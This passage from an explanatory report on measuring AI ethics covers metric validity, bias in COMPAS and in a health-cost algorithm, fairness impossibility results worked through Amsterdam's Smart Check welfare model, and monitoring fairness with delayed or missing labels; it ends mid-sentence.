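Content validity is the extent to which a metric covers a whole concept and nothing else. COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, falls short because its makers defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years. That definition includes false arrests and misses crimes that never lead to an arrest. If the police watch one neighbourhood more closely than another, its residents will appear to reoffend more often even if they do not.

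Convergent validity is the extent to which a metric agrees with other sound measures of the same concept. Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025), in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, ranked a set of language models for bias with several widely used methods and got clearly different rankings. An operator that used one of these rankings to choose a model might have chosen a different model if it had used another method.

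Agreement between metrics is weak evidence if they share a flaw. Two programs that both treat arrests as crimes, for example, will tend to agree. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) therefore requires that measures of one concept agree and also that they correlate more strongly with each other than with measures of something else. Tools that detect toxic language have had trouble meeting the second requirement. Truong and colleagues cite a finding that these tools flagged speech from minority groups twice as often as other content, which suggests that they were partly measuring dialect.

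Predictive validity is how well a metric predicts related things that are not part of it. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) checked whether standard tests for gender bias predict how models behave in realistic use. In the standard tests, models read contrived sentences and decide, for example, whether "she" refers to the physician or the secretary. In the realistic tasks, models wrote bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary product users, and exercises for learners of English, all about people in 40 occupations.

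Lum and colleagues used three metrics in both settings. Let *p*ₘ be the share of texts about a given occupation in which the person is a man, and *p*_f the share in which the person is a woman. Two of the metrics are

neutrality = average of |*p*ₘ − *p*_f| over all occupations

skew = average of (*p*ₘ − *p*_f) over all occupations

If a model makes 90% of nurses women and 90% of engineers men, its neutrality score is 0.8, which is far from parity, but its skew is zero because the two imbalances cancel. The third metric measures how closely the texts follow gender stereotypes about each occupation.

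Among three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 model, the middle one was the least biased on all three standard tests. On three realistic tasks, each scored with three metrics, it was the least biased in two of the nine comparisons. A model picked at random would be the least biased in three on average. The realistic tasks also produced conflicting results, so even a good test based on bedtime stories may be of little use for judging a benefits chatbot.

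The study covered seven models, all now old, and one type of bias, but more recent work also finds that bias scores depend on the setting. In *Contextual StereoSet* (2026), all 13 models tested produced more stereotypes when the prompt was set in 1990 than when it was set in 2030. Some of that difference may fairly reflect the period, but this is hard to judge without knowing how people would respond to the same prompts. These results are a reason to measure bias in production, where an operator can examine the answers its own users receive.

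Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use a measurement. Many US school districts rated teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores and used the ratings in employment decisions. Jacobs and Wallach report that teachers narrowed their lessons to suit the tests, and that one widely used rating system consistently gave lower scores to teachers in schools with more poor or non-white pupils.

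Whether consequences belong under validity is debatable. In another of Jacobs and Wallach's examples, a designer sets the height of a kitchen counter by someone's standing height, and a wheelchair user can't reach it. The designer used an accurate measurement badly. The case of the teachers is more convincing, because using a metric can change what it measures when people can react to it. Once the teachers taught to the test, their pupils' scores became worse evidence of good teaching.

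### Health-care costs as a proxy for need

In a well-known example of a misleading proxy, American health systems used a commercial program to select patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The program was meant to find people with complex health needs, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, compared the program's scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

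The health system automatically identified patients for enrolment if their scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked primary care doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26.3% more active chronic conditions than White patients, with an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8. Measures of blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. The researchers simulated a fairer selection, in which sicker Black patients below the cut-off replaced healthier White patients above it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

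The program did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. Comparing predicted and actual costs by race would have revealed little wrong. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably because of barriers to care and the way the health system treats them. Jacobs and Wallach see a failure of content validity, because costs reflect access to care as well as illness. They also see a failure of predictive validity, because patients with equal predicted costs were not equally healthy.

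Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three new models that differed only in the outcome they predicted. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

| Outcome predicted | Black patients in this group | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
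| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The models differ by less than five percentage points in the costs or conditions they capture, but the Black share of the group nearly doubles from one model to another. When the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients, it found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Predicting a combination of health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

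Part of the disagreement is about the concept. The programme was also meant to save money, and Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that predicting costs is reasonable for that purpose. The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because a condition enters the records only after a doctor has diagnosed it. People who see doctors less often may therefore look healthier than they are, and the true gap could be larger than the study suggests.

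### Attributes, hazards and harms

Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem because they could compare the scores with the patients' health. Published ethical metrics seldom come with a comparable check. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) examined 791 measures from 257 papers, using distinctions from safety engineering. An attribute is an observable property of a system or one of its parts. A hazard is a condition in which one or more attributes are outside their expected range, making harm possible. Harm is what people suffer from the system's use. A criterion is the standard that separates acceptable values of an attribute from hazardous ones.

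At the council, the gap between two groups' false positive rates is an attribute. If the criterion is a gap of at most 5 percentage points, a gap of 8 is a hazard. Harm occurs when an honest claimant loses her payments during an investigation and can't pay the rent. The hazard may be present in a month when nobody loses money because investigators clear everyone quickly, and a claimant can lose her payments even when the gap is zero.

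Rismani and colleagues searched two databases of computing research for papers published between January 2017 and August 2023. They also followed citations and asked three experts for suggestions, and stopped collecting papers in February 2024. They kept peer-reviewed papers that proposed a way to measure how well a system follows any of 11 principles of AI ethics. Two researchers independently classified the first 100 measures by attribute, hazard and harm, and the lead author then classified most of the rest, so the classification depends a good deal on one person's judgement.

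Fairness accounts for 46.4% of the measures, transparency for 21.1%, privacy for 14.2% and trust for 10.6%. Together, these four principles cover about 90% of the measures, some of which fall under more than one principle. The other seven principles, which include dignity and responsibility, account for the rest. Most measures assess the model or its output, and only a quarter assess how people interact with that output.

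Of the measures, 213 (26.9%) came with explicit criteria for interpreting them. Not every measure needs such criteria, but without them an operator can see a number rise without knowing whether the rise indicates a hazard.

In the papers they reviewed, Rismani and colleagues found no measurement of a single component that anyone had traced empirically to a harm users experienced. One of the measures, the HONEST score, is the share of a model's sentence completions that contain offensive content. It doesn't measure how those completions affect readers. Corvi and colleagues also distinguish a system's behaviour from its effects on people. They point out that some effects, such as people withdrawing from public debate, can't be measured from the system's output alone and require studies of human behaviour over time.

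This doesn't prove that the measures are unrelated to harm. Researchers who propose a new measure rarely follow users for years, and relevant studies may have appeared in medical or social science journals that the search didn't cover. The search also ended too early to include most measures designed for recent text generators. Still, an engineer who monitors brake wear can rely on tests that link worn brakes to longer stopping distances. Without similar evidence for an ethical metric, an operator can report that a hazard has become less common, but not that fewer people have suffered harm.

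The papers also contained little about monitoring. None discussed how its measures could support long-term use, although a few tracked energy consumption or carbon emissions throughout training and deployment. An operator that puts one of the other measures on a dashboard will have to find out for itself how much the readings vary from month to month when nothing important has changed.

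## Fairness: the competing criteria and why they conflict

Fairness accounts for nearly half of the published measures of AI ethics, but those measures are based on different ideas of what fairness requires. A model can appear biased against one group by one measure and against a different group by another, even when both are calculated correctly. This happened with a model Amsterdam built to screen welfare applications, and part of the explanation is arithmetic.

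### Four rates and four complaints

A group fairness criterion requires some rate to be the same for different groups, such as men and women. Four common criteria use rates calculated from the confusion matrix. In the table, TP, FP and TN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and true negatives in a group, and N is the group's size.

| Criterion | Rate that must be equal | Complaint when it is not |
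|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | (TP + FP) / N | The system puts people like me under suspicion more often. |
| Equal false positive rates | FP / (FP + TN) | I did nothing wrong, and innocent people in my group run a higher risk of a flag. |
| Equal false discovery rates | FP / (TP + FP) | A flag against someone like me is more often mistaken, but officials act on it all the same. |
| Equal false positive shares | FP / N | My group bears more than its share of mistaken investigations. |

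An operator can compare groups' selection rates without ground truth. But when base rates differ, even a perfectly accurate model would select the groups at different rates. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers equal selection rates suitable for hiring and university admissions, where the law may require them, but hard to justify for predicting crime.

Of the other three rates, the false positive rate is the hardest to monitor, because it requires knowing the outcomes of people the system did not flag. The names are also easy to confuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, for example, defines the false positive rate as the share of flagged people who should not have been flagged, which is usually called the false discovery rate.

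The best-known dispute over these criteria concerns COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Both findings were correct because ProPublica compared false positive rates, while Northpointe in effect compared false discovery rates.

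### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, its model for screening welfare applications, in 2019. Until then a caseworker had reviewed each application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to flag fewer applications than the caseworkers did, find more errors among those it flagged, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

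Smart Check scored each application on 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations to predict which applications were "investigation-worthy". Staff investigated the flagged applications and made the decisions themselves.

Most of the detailed figures come from *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. The newsroom wrote its own tests, and the city ran them on confidential data and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports had to place some trust in the city, which could not fully reproduce its earlier results, but the newsroom saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers.

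The city chose equal false positive shares as its definition of fairness. Officials reasoned that a needless investigation harms the person investigated, so each group should bear the same burden of such mistakes. They rejected equal false discovery rates because they thought that criterion was about the efficiency of predictions and did not account for the overall effect on vulnerable groups.

The first model did badly by the city's own standard.

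| First model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on three of the four rates, and their false positive share was about 30% higher. But the false discovery rate, the share of flags that were mistaken, was higher for Dutch applicants. The model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city then checked its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women.

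To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data, changing how much each past case influenced what the model learned. Among investigation-worthy applicants, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among the other applicants. This weakened the link in the data between having a non-Western nationality and being investigation-worthy, so characteristics associated with nationality became less useful for prediction.

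After the change, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants were almost equal, but the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and that gap widened too. The city had not looked at parenthood in its bias analysis.

Some critics thought no correction would be enough. In March 2022, the Participation Council, a 15-member body of benefit recipients and advocates, called on the city to abandon the experiment, arguing that the model was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that reweighting by nationality might still leave migrant women worse off than other applicants.

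### The live pilot

The city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. Lighthouse Reports gives the pilot's dates as June to August, whereas the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register gives April to July. Internal tests had suggested the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In the pilot, it flagged more applications than they had, and its flags were hardly more likely than theirs to identify a real problem.

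The bias also reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The caseworkers' errors were skewed in the same directions.

The model probably raised too many flags because its threshold was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people on welfare. A higher threshold could have fixed this. The reversal is harder to explain. The city had fitted its correction to past cases, so it would not necessarily suit new ones, but some of the change may be sampling error.

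Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with so much bias. Staff had wanted about another year to improve it. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024.

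Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose decisions it had also found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected that going back was also a decision and that the old process did not get the same scrutiny. This is a fair criticism of the city's comparison, but it doesn't address the objection of the Participation Council, which had always thought the existing process discriminatory and did not want an algorithm added to it.

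### Why the rates cannot all be equal

The first model's figures imply a base rate for each group, meaning the share of applicants who were investigation-worthy. The false positive share is the false positive rate multiplied by the share of people who should not be flagged. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate therefore shows that 53% of Dutch applicants (13.70 / 25.86) and 40% of non-Dutch applicants (17.68 / 43.88) should not have been flagged. The base rates were the remaining 47% and 60%, approximately.

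We can also calculate the true positive rate, or recall, for each group. The model correctly flagged 34.58% − 13.70% = 20.88% of all Dutch applicants. Since 47% of Dutch applicants were investigation-worthy, it found about 44% of the investigation-worthy ones. It correctly flagged 35.36% of all non-Dutch applicants, which gives a true positive rate of about 59%.

These quantities are tied together. In a group of N people with base rate *p*, the model makes N × (1 − *p*) × FPR false positives and N × *p* × TPR true positives, where FPR and TPR are the false and true positive rates. Dividing the false positives by the true positives gives

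FDR / (1 − FDR) = [(1 − *p*) × FPR] / [*p* × TPR]

where FDR is the false discovery rate. Rearranging gives

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [FDR / (1 − FDR)] × TPR

For Dutch applicants the right-hand side is 0.888 × 0.656 × 0.444, or about 26%. For non-Dutch applicants it is 1.482 × 0.500 × 0.592, or about 44%. Both match the published false positive rates.

Chouldechova derived this identity to explain the COMPAS dispute. If two groups have the same false discovery rate and the same true positive rate, the last two factors are equal, so different base rates must produce different false positive rates. In Chouldechova's data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. Under those conditions, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have to be about 1.6 times the rate for White defendants. Northpointe could not have removed the gap in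 false positive rates that ProPublica found without accepting a difference in false discovery rates or true positive rates.

The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. It also disappears for these three rates if the model produces no false positives, even if it misses some true cases, because the false positive and false discovery rates are then both zero.

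Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2017), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for models that give each person a probability. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people with a score of 0.3, for instance, 30% have the predicted condition in each group.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the condition receive the same average score, *x*, in both groups.
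- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have it receive the same average score, *y*, in both groups.

Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so *p* = *p* × *x* + (1 − *p*) × *y*, where *p* is the base rate, *x* is the average score of people who have the outcome, and *y* is the average score of those who don't. This rearranges to *p* / (1 − *p*) = *y* / (1 − *x*). If *x* and *y* are the same for both groups, the base rates must be too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where *x* is 1 and *y* is 0. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to caseworkers as much as to software.

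Amsterdam's criterion, equal false positive shares, conflicts with equal false positive rates. If the city had achieved a false positive share of exactly 15% in both groups, with the base rates above, the false positive rates would have been about 28% for Dutch applicants and 37% for non-Dutch applicants. A non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have been more likely to be flagged than a Dutch applicant in the same position. The two measures differ because the false positive share is calculated over everyone in a group, including people whose applications do merit investigation. Amsterdam's criterion is compatible with equal selection rates and equal false discovery rates. The false positive share is the product of those two rates, so if both are equal across groups, the shares are equal too.

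The base rates may be unreliable. They resemble the city's training data far more than its ordinary caseload, and they depend on investigators' judgements, which the city admitted were partly subjective. If investigators were quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, some of the difference between 47% and 60% is the result of bias. The identity holds for any set of labels, so it cannot be used to detect bias in them.

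### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out equality between groups on all the criteria at once when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. Lighthouse Reports overstates this result when it compares fairness to a game of "whack a mole", in which reducing bias on one definition always increases it on another.

If Amsterdam had discarded a random half of the first model's flags, the gaps in selection rates, false positive rates and false positive shares would all have halved, and the false discovery rates would have stayed the same on average. The city would have missed more applications that merited investigation, but no gap would have grown.

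A more accurate model can do better than that. Take 1,000 Dutch applicants, of whom 470 are investigation-worthy, and 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, of whom 600 are. Suppose a new model finds 80% of the investigation-worthy applications in each group and wrongly flags 90 Dutch and 80 non-Dutch people.

| Gap between the groups (percentage points) | First model | More accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 18.5 | 9.4 |
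| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 3.0 |

Every gap is smaller, but such progress has a limit. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, under which a model can come close to meeting all three of their conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect.

Trade-offs are much more likely when an operator adjusts a model without making it more accurate, as Amsterdam did. After reweighting, the model probably flagged non-Dutch applicants only on stronger evidence of a problem. It would then wrongly flag fewer of them, and the remaining flags would be more reliable. Flags against non-Dutch applicants were already more reliable than those against Dutch applicants, so the gap in false discovery rates would widen.

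### Criteria that look past the group

A model can treat people unequally even when its rates are equal across groups. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a model that favours a group on one characteristic and penalises it on another, so the two biases cancel out in the group's average. Individual members still gain or lose because of their group.

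Individual fairness requires a system to treat similar people similarly. In one common form, the difference between two people's scores must be no larger than the distance between the people, on some agreed scale:

|score(*a*) − score(*b*)| ≤ distance(*a*, *b*)

Monitoring whether similar people are treated similarly is difficult because it requires a scale of similarity. Someone has to decide, for example, whether a claimant who has moved four times because of short leases is similar to one who has never moved, and this can't be determined from the system's logs. An operator who chooses a scale must then compare pairs of people, which is more work than counting errors by group.

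Counterfactual fairness requires that a person's result would have been the same had they belonged to a different group. A live system records only what happened to people as members of their actual groups. Amsterdam could not have tested Smart Check by switching an applicant's nationality from Moroccan to Dutch, because the model did not use nationality as an input. For such a test, the city would have needed a causal account of how nationality affects people's savings, housing and earlier use of benefits.

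Some philosophers doubt that such an account is possible for categories such as race and sex. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an example from Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, in which a hiring model isn't given applicants' sex but favours mathematics graduates. If being steered towards mathematics is part of what it is to be a man in a given society, it may be impossible to change an applicant's sex without also changing the degree. Others think researchers can avoid the problem by varying only the signals of race or sex, such as the name on an application. Either way, an operator has to defend a theory of what defines the group before it can report a result.

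### Whether a gap is unfair or only evidence of unfairness

If fairness required equality on every criterion, the theorem would mean that imperfect predictions are almost always unfair. Philosophers have therefore asked whether violating a criterion makes a system unfair or is only evidence that it might be unfair.

*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) tests eleven criteria against an imaginary case. Each person receives a coin at random and then goes at random to room A or B. Every coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. Suppose the coins then land heads at exactly the rates on their labels.

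| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| Selection rate | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False discovery rate | 25% | 40% |
| False positive share | 15% | 20% |

The algorithm treats nobody differently because of their room, and no other method would predict better. It still violates ten of the eleven criteria, even though the base rates are equal. It also violates Amsterdam's criterion, which is not on Hedden's list. The gaps arise because room A happens to have clearer cases, with chances further from one half. Hedden concludes that none of the ten is necessary for fairness, though violating them may be some evidence of unfairness. The algorithm satisfies the eleventh criterion, calibration within groups. Hedden thinks this one is probably necessary, because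 without it the same score would mean different things for different groups.

Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a reply to the coin example written with Viganò, Heitz and Loi. They object that the algorithm reads each coin's own chance from its label, whereas a real model judges one person by how other people behaved. Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, answers that the example is easy to repair. If the coins came from factory batches and the labels recorded how earlier coins from the same batch had landed, the algorithm would be relying on other cases and would still be fair.

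A more serious difficulty is that room membership affects nothing, while nationality can affect where people live, what they own and how closely officials have watched them. Hedden accepts this difference, but says that one fair case that violates a criterion is enough to show that the criterion isn't necessary for fairness. That seems logically right, but it gives an operator little help with a gap between real groups. The philosophers Lazar and Stone offer more guidance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve that accuracy without unreasonably worsening predictions for others.

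Calibration also has counterexamples. Fleisher imagines a city that must decide which houses to check for lead paint, which is more common in the homes of Black families. Missing a house could poison a child and treating one is cheap, so the city gives every house the maximum score. Houses with that score are more likely to contain lead if the homeowner is Black than if the homeowner is White, which breaks calibration, but nobody has grounds to complain. Lippert-Rasmussen similarly argues in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that in ordinary hiring people don't regard a lack of calibration as proof of unfair bias.

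Calibration is not enough for fairness either. A bank that wanted to exclude Black neighbourhoods could score loan applicants by postcode alone, and the scores would still be calibrated if Black and White residents of the same postcode defaulted equally often.

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) questions whether measures like calibration are about fairness at all. If a high score is equally reliable for two groups, an official knows what to believe about a person with that score, but fairness usually concerns what the official then does. Hellman gives more weight to the ratio of false positives to false negatives, because it may reveal that a system trades off the two kinds of mistake differently for different groups.

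In Amsterdam's first model, the false positive rate divided by the false negative rate was about 0.47 for Dutch applicants and 1.08 for non-Dutch applicants. Relative to the rate at which it missed cases, the model's rate of wrongly flagging applicants was more than twice as high for the non-Dutch group. Hellman would treat this difference as a warning that the data might contain bias or that the model might compound an earlier injustice, but not as proof, since the ratio also depends on base rates. Even when base rates are equal, the ratios can differ without any injustice, as in Hedden's example of two rooms, where they are 3 and 1.

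Hedden and Hellman therefore agree that unequal errors are not in themselves unfair. They differ mainly over what fairness applies to. Hedden assesses the prediction separately from its use, so a fair algorithm can contribute to an unfair decision, and the remedy may be to change the decision or the society around it. This distinction matters little to someone under investigation. Hellman's emphasis on action is more useful here because production monitoring covers the whole system, including what officials do with a score.

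Fleisher treats all the criteria, including calibration, as evidence about fairness. How much a gap between groups reveals depends on what the system is for. In an example Fleisher takes from Castro, a court offers free anger-management counselling to defendants whom a model rates as likely to be violent, and men have a much higher false positive rate than women. A needless offer of counselling harms nobody, but the same gap would be alarming if the rating led to jail. Equal rates can also be misleading, because an operator can equalise false positive rates by making the model worse for the group that had been doing better, which helps no one.

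An operator that treats gaps as evidence may explain away every one it finds. In the coin example, the innocent explanation is true because Hedden stipulated it. A city would have to investigate whether the labels were biased, for instance by having a second team review old cases without seeing the applicants' nationality.

Hilde Weerts, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, similarly found in a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights that fairness methods can measure how many more men than women a hiring model selects, but cannot determine whether there is a good reason for the difference or which applicants to compare, according to Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*. Weerts also warns against simply instructing a model to select equal numbers of men and women, since there are many ways to do so. For example, an employer could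 meet that target by choosing carefully among the men and at random among the women.

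## Fairness: measuring it on live decisions

To compare error rates between groups, an operator needs to know which group each person belongs to and what the right decision about them would have been. Research datasets usually record both. An operator monitoring live decisions often has neither at first, and after obtaining them has to judge a gap in error rates from a few hundred cases while new ones keep arriving.

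### Outcomes that come late or only for some people

The council learns the truth only about the claims it investigates. This is a case of selective labels, in which a decision determines whose outcomes the operator learns. Which outcomes are missing depends on the decision. For example, a bank that refuses the applicants its model flags as likely to default never finds out which of them would have repaid.

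| Rate to compare between groups | Council that investigates flagged claims | Bank that refuses flagged applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | known | known |
| False discovery rate | known | unknown |
| False positive share | known | unknown |
| False positive rate | unknown | unknown |

The bank therefore can't measure how often it refuses applicants who would have repaid. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness: A Runtime Perspective*, note that lending research usually assumes that repayment is observed whatever the bank decides, which is false for anyone who doesn't get a loan.

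The missing outcomes make some rates more uncertain than others. In the earlier example, the council flagged 120 of 1,000 claims, of which 80 were fraudulent and 40 honest, and never examined the other 880. If between 0% and 10% of those 880 were fraudulent, the false positive rate would be between 4.3% (40 / 920) and 4.8% (40 / 832), which is precise enough for most purposes, but recall could be anywhere from 48% (80 / 168) to 100%.

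The council could narrow this range by investigating a random sample of unflagged claims. If it checked 100 and found two frauds, its best estimate would be about 18 missed frauds in all. With only two cases, though, the 95% confidence interval for recall would still run from about 56% to 98%. The check would also put 98 honest people through an investigation without any suspicion against them. The bank could similarly lend to some applicants it would normally refuse, but this would cost money and might leave some of them with debts they can't repay.

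Late outcomes cause a subtler error, because good and bad outcomes can take different lengths of time to settle. If reoffending means a new offence within two years, a defendant who reoffends after a month has a known outcome at once, but the outcome for one who never reoffends is unknown until the two years are over. A monitor that counted only settled cases would show nearly all recent defendants as reoffenders. If it treated everyone who had not yet reoffended as a non-reoffender, it would count some correct predictions as false positives. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025), in *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, built monitors that link each prediction to later events for the same person and apply a time limit. This corrects the counting, but a false positive rate for people with a full two years of follow-up still describes decisions that are at least two years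 old.

### Group membership that arrives late

Operators often don't record race or ethnicity, and when they do, the information can arrive after the first reports. Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?*, measured this delay in the records of more than 1,000 primary care practices across all 50 US states. They studied 5,310,700 adults whose race or ethnicity eventually reached a national registry. For 73% of them, the information arrived later than it could have, and for more than half, the delay was at least 60 days.

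The registry keeps a dated copy of every change, so the researchers could reconstruct what an analyst would have seen at any past date. They took 1,776,729 patients from the first quarter of 2018 and calculated how common six diagnoses, tests and procedures were in each racial group. An analyst working immediately after the quarter ended would have had to leave out the 41% of patients whose race was still missing. The researchers then repeated the calculation with the race data available at later dates, keeping the medical data for that quarter fixed so that any change in the results came from the late data on race.

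| Diagnosis, test or procedure | Average error in a group's rate (percentage points) | Average error in the gap between two groups (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Hypertension | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Depression | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Depression screening | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Electrocardiogram | 3.86 | 2.06 |
| Blood sugar test (HbA1c) | 4.78 | 1.34 |

The early rates were mostly too low, because patients with late records tended to be older and less healthy. The gaps between groups were less affected, because errors in the same direction partly cancel. For the blood sugar test, the early rates were about 5.3 points too low for both Black and White patients, so the gap between them hardly changed. For electrocardiograms, they were 5.0 points too low for Asian and Pacific Islander patients but only 1.1 points too low for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, which distorted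 the gap between those groups by almost 4 points.

The national errors were fairly small, but errors for individual states and practices could be much larger. In Arkansas, the first figures would have shown almost no difference in hypertension between Hispanic patients and Asian and Pacific Islander patients, but the later ones showed a gap of more than 5 points. In individual practices, where someone would have to act on the figures, 13% of the estimates were wrong by more than 10 points.

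Gosciak and colleagues also tried estimating the missing race from patients' names and addresses, as analysts often do. The estimates brought each group's rates closer to the final figures on average, but they significantly reduced the errors in the gaps between groups for only three of the six measures. They identified Hispanic patients much more accurately than American Indian and Alaska Native patients.

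The study examines differences in health and care rather than model errors, and it excludes the roughly 11% of patients whose race never became available. It also dates each record by its arrival in the registry, which may be later than when the patient gave the information. Even so, an operator that publishes a fairness figure once and never recalculates it could make the same mistake. Gosciak and colleagues warn that an organisation could also exploit the delay by reporting while the incomplete data look favourable.

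### Estimating a gap without knowing who is in which group

If an operator never learns which group each person belongs to, it can sometimes calculate the range of gaps consistent with the data it has. Suppose a bank receives applications from 100 manual workers and approves 60. It has no record of ethnicity, but census data suggest that 50 of the applicants belong to a minority. At one extreme, all 40 refusals went to minority applicants, so the bank approved 20% of the minority and 100% of the majority. At the other extreme, the figures are reversed. The gap could be anything up to 80 points in either direction. If the bank had approved 90 applicants, the limit would be 20 points, because there would be only 10 refusals.

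*Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning to a bank that knows applicants' savings and occupations and can consult public data on occupation and ethnicity. The method generates combinations of the three characteristics that agree with both sources and calculates the gap in approvals for each one. In 25,000 simulated cases, the range of these gaps always contained the true gap, but it was 57 percentage points wide on average. The average of the possible gaps was almost exactly right over all the cases together, but in a single case it typically missed the true gap by about 15 points.

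An analyst can get one figure instead of a range by assuming that ethnicity is unrelated to savings among people in the same occupation. For the 100 manual workers, this means assuming that the bank approves the same share of both ethnic groups, but whether it does is what the bank was trying to find out. Ramineni and colleagues found the assumption accurate on COMPAS data but less accurate on an income dataset.

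A range can be useful even when it is wide. On the income data, every possible ratio of the groups' selection rates was below 0.8, and US employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. An operator could act on that without knowing the exact ratio. The method has only been shown to work with three characteristics that each take two values, and the number of combinations grows exponentially as more characteristics are added.

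Missing labels also affect the choice of a remedy. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) used US census data to simulate audits that recommend one of five ways of training or adjusting a model. Hiding some or all of the race and sex labels changed the recommendation in 37% of comparisons, but repeating an audit with every label present changed it in 54%, because each run drew different rows of data and made different random choices. Tomar hid the labels from the training methods but kept them for measuring gaps between groups, so the result doesn't show that audits can do without labels. It suggests that operators should find out how much a figure varies by chance before they explain a change in it.

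### How many cases it takes

Chance can produce a gap even when an operator has complete data. Suppose a city's fraud model wrongly flags 10% of honest claimants in one group and 12% in another. The city wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference (the test's power) with a test that has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm when the rates are equal. The usual approximation for the number of honest claimants it needs in each group is

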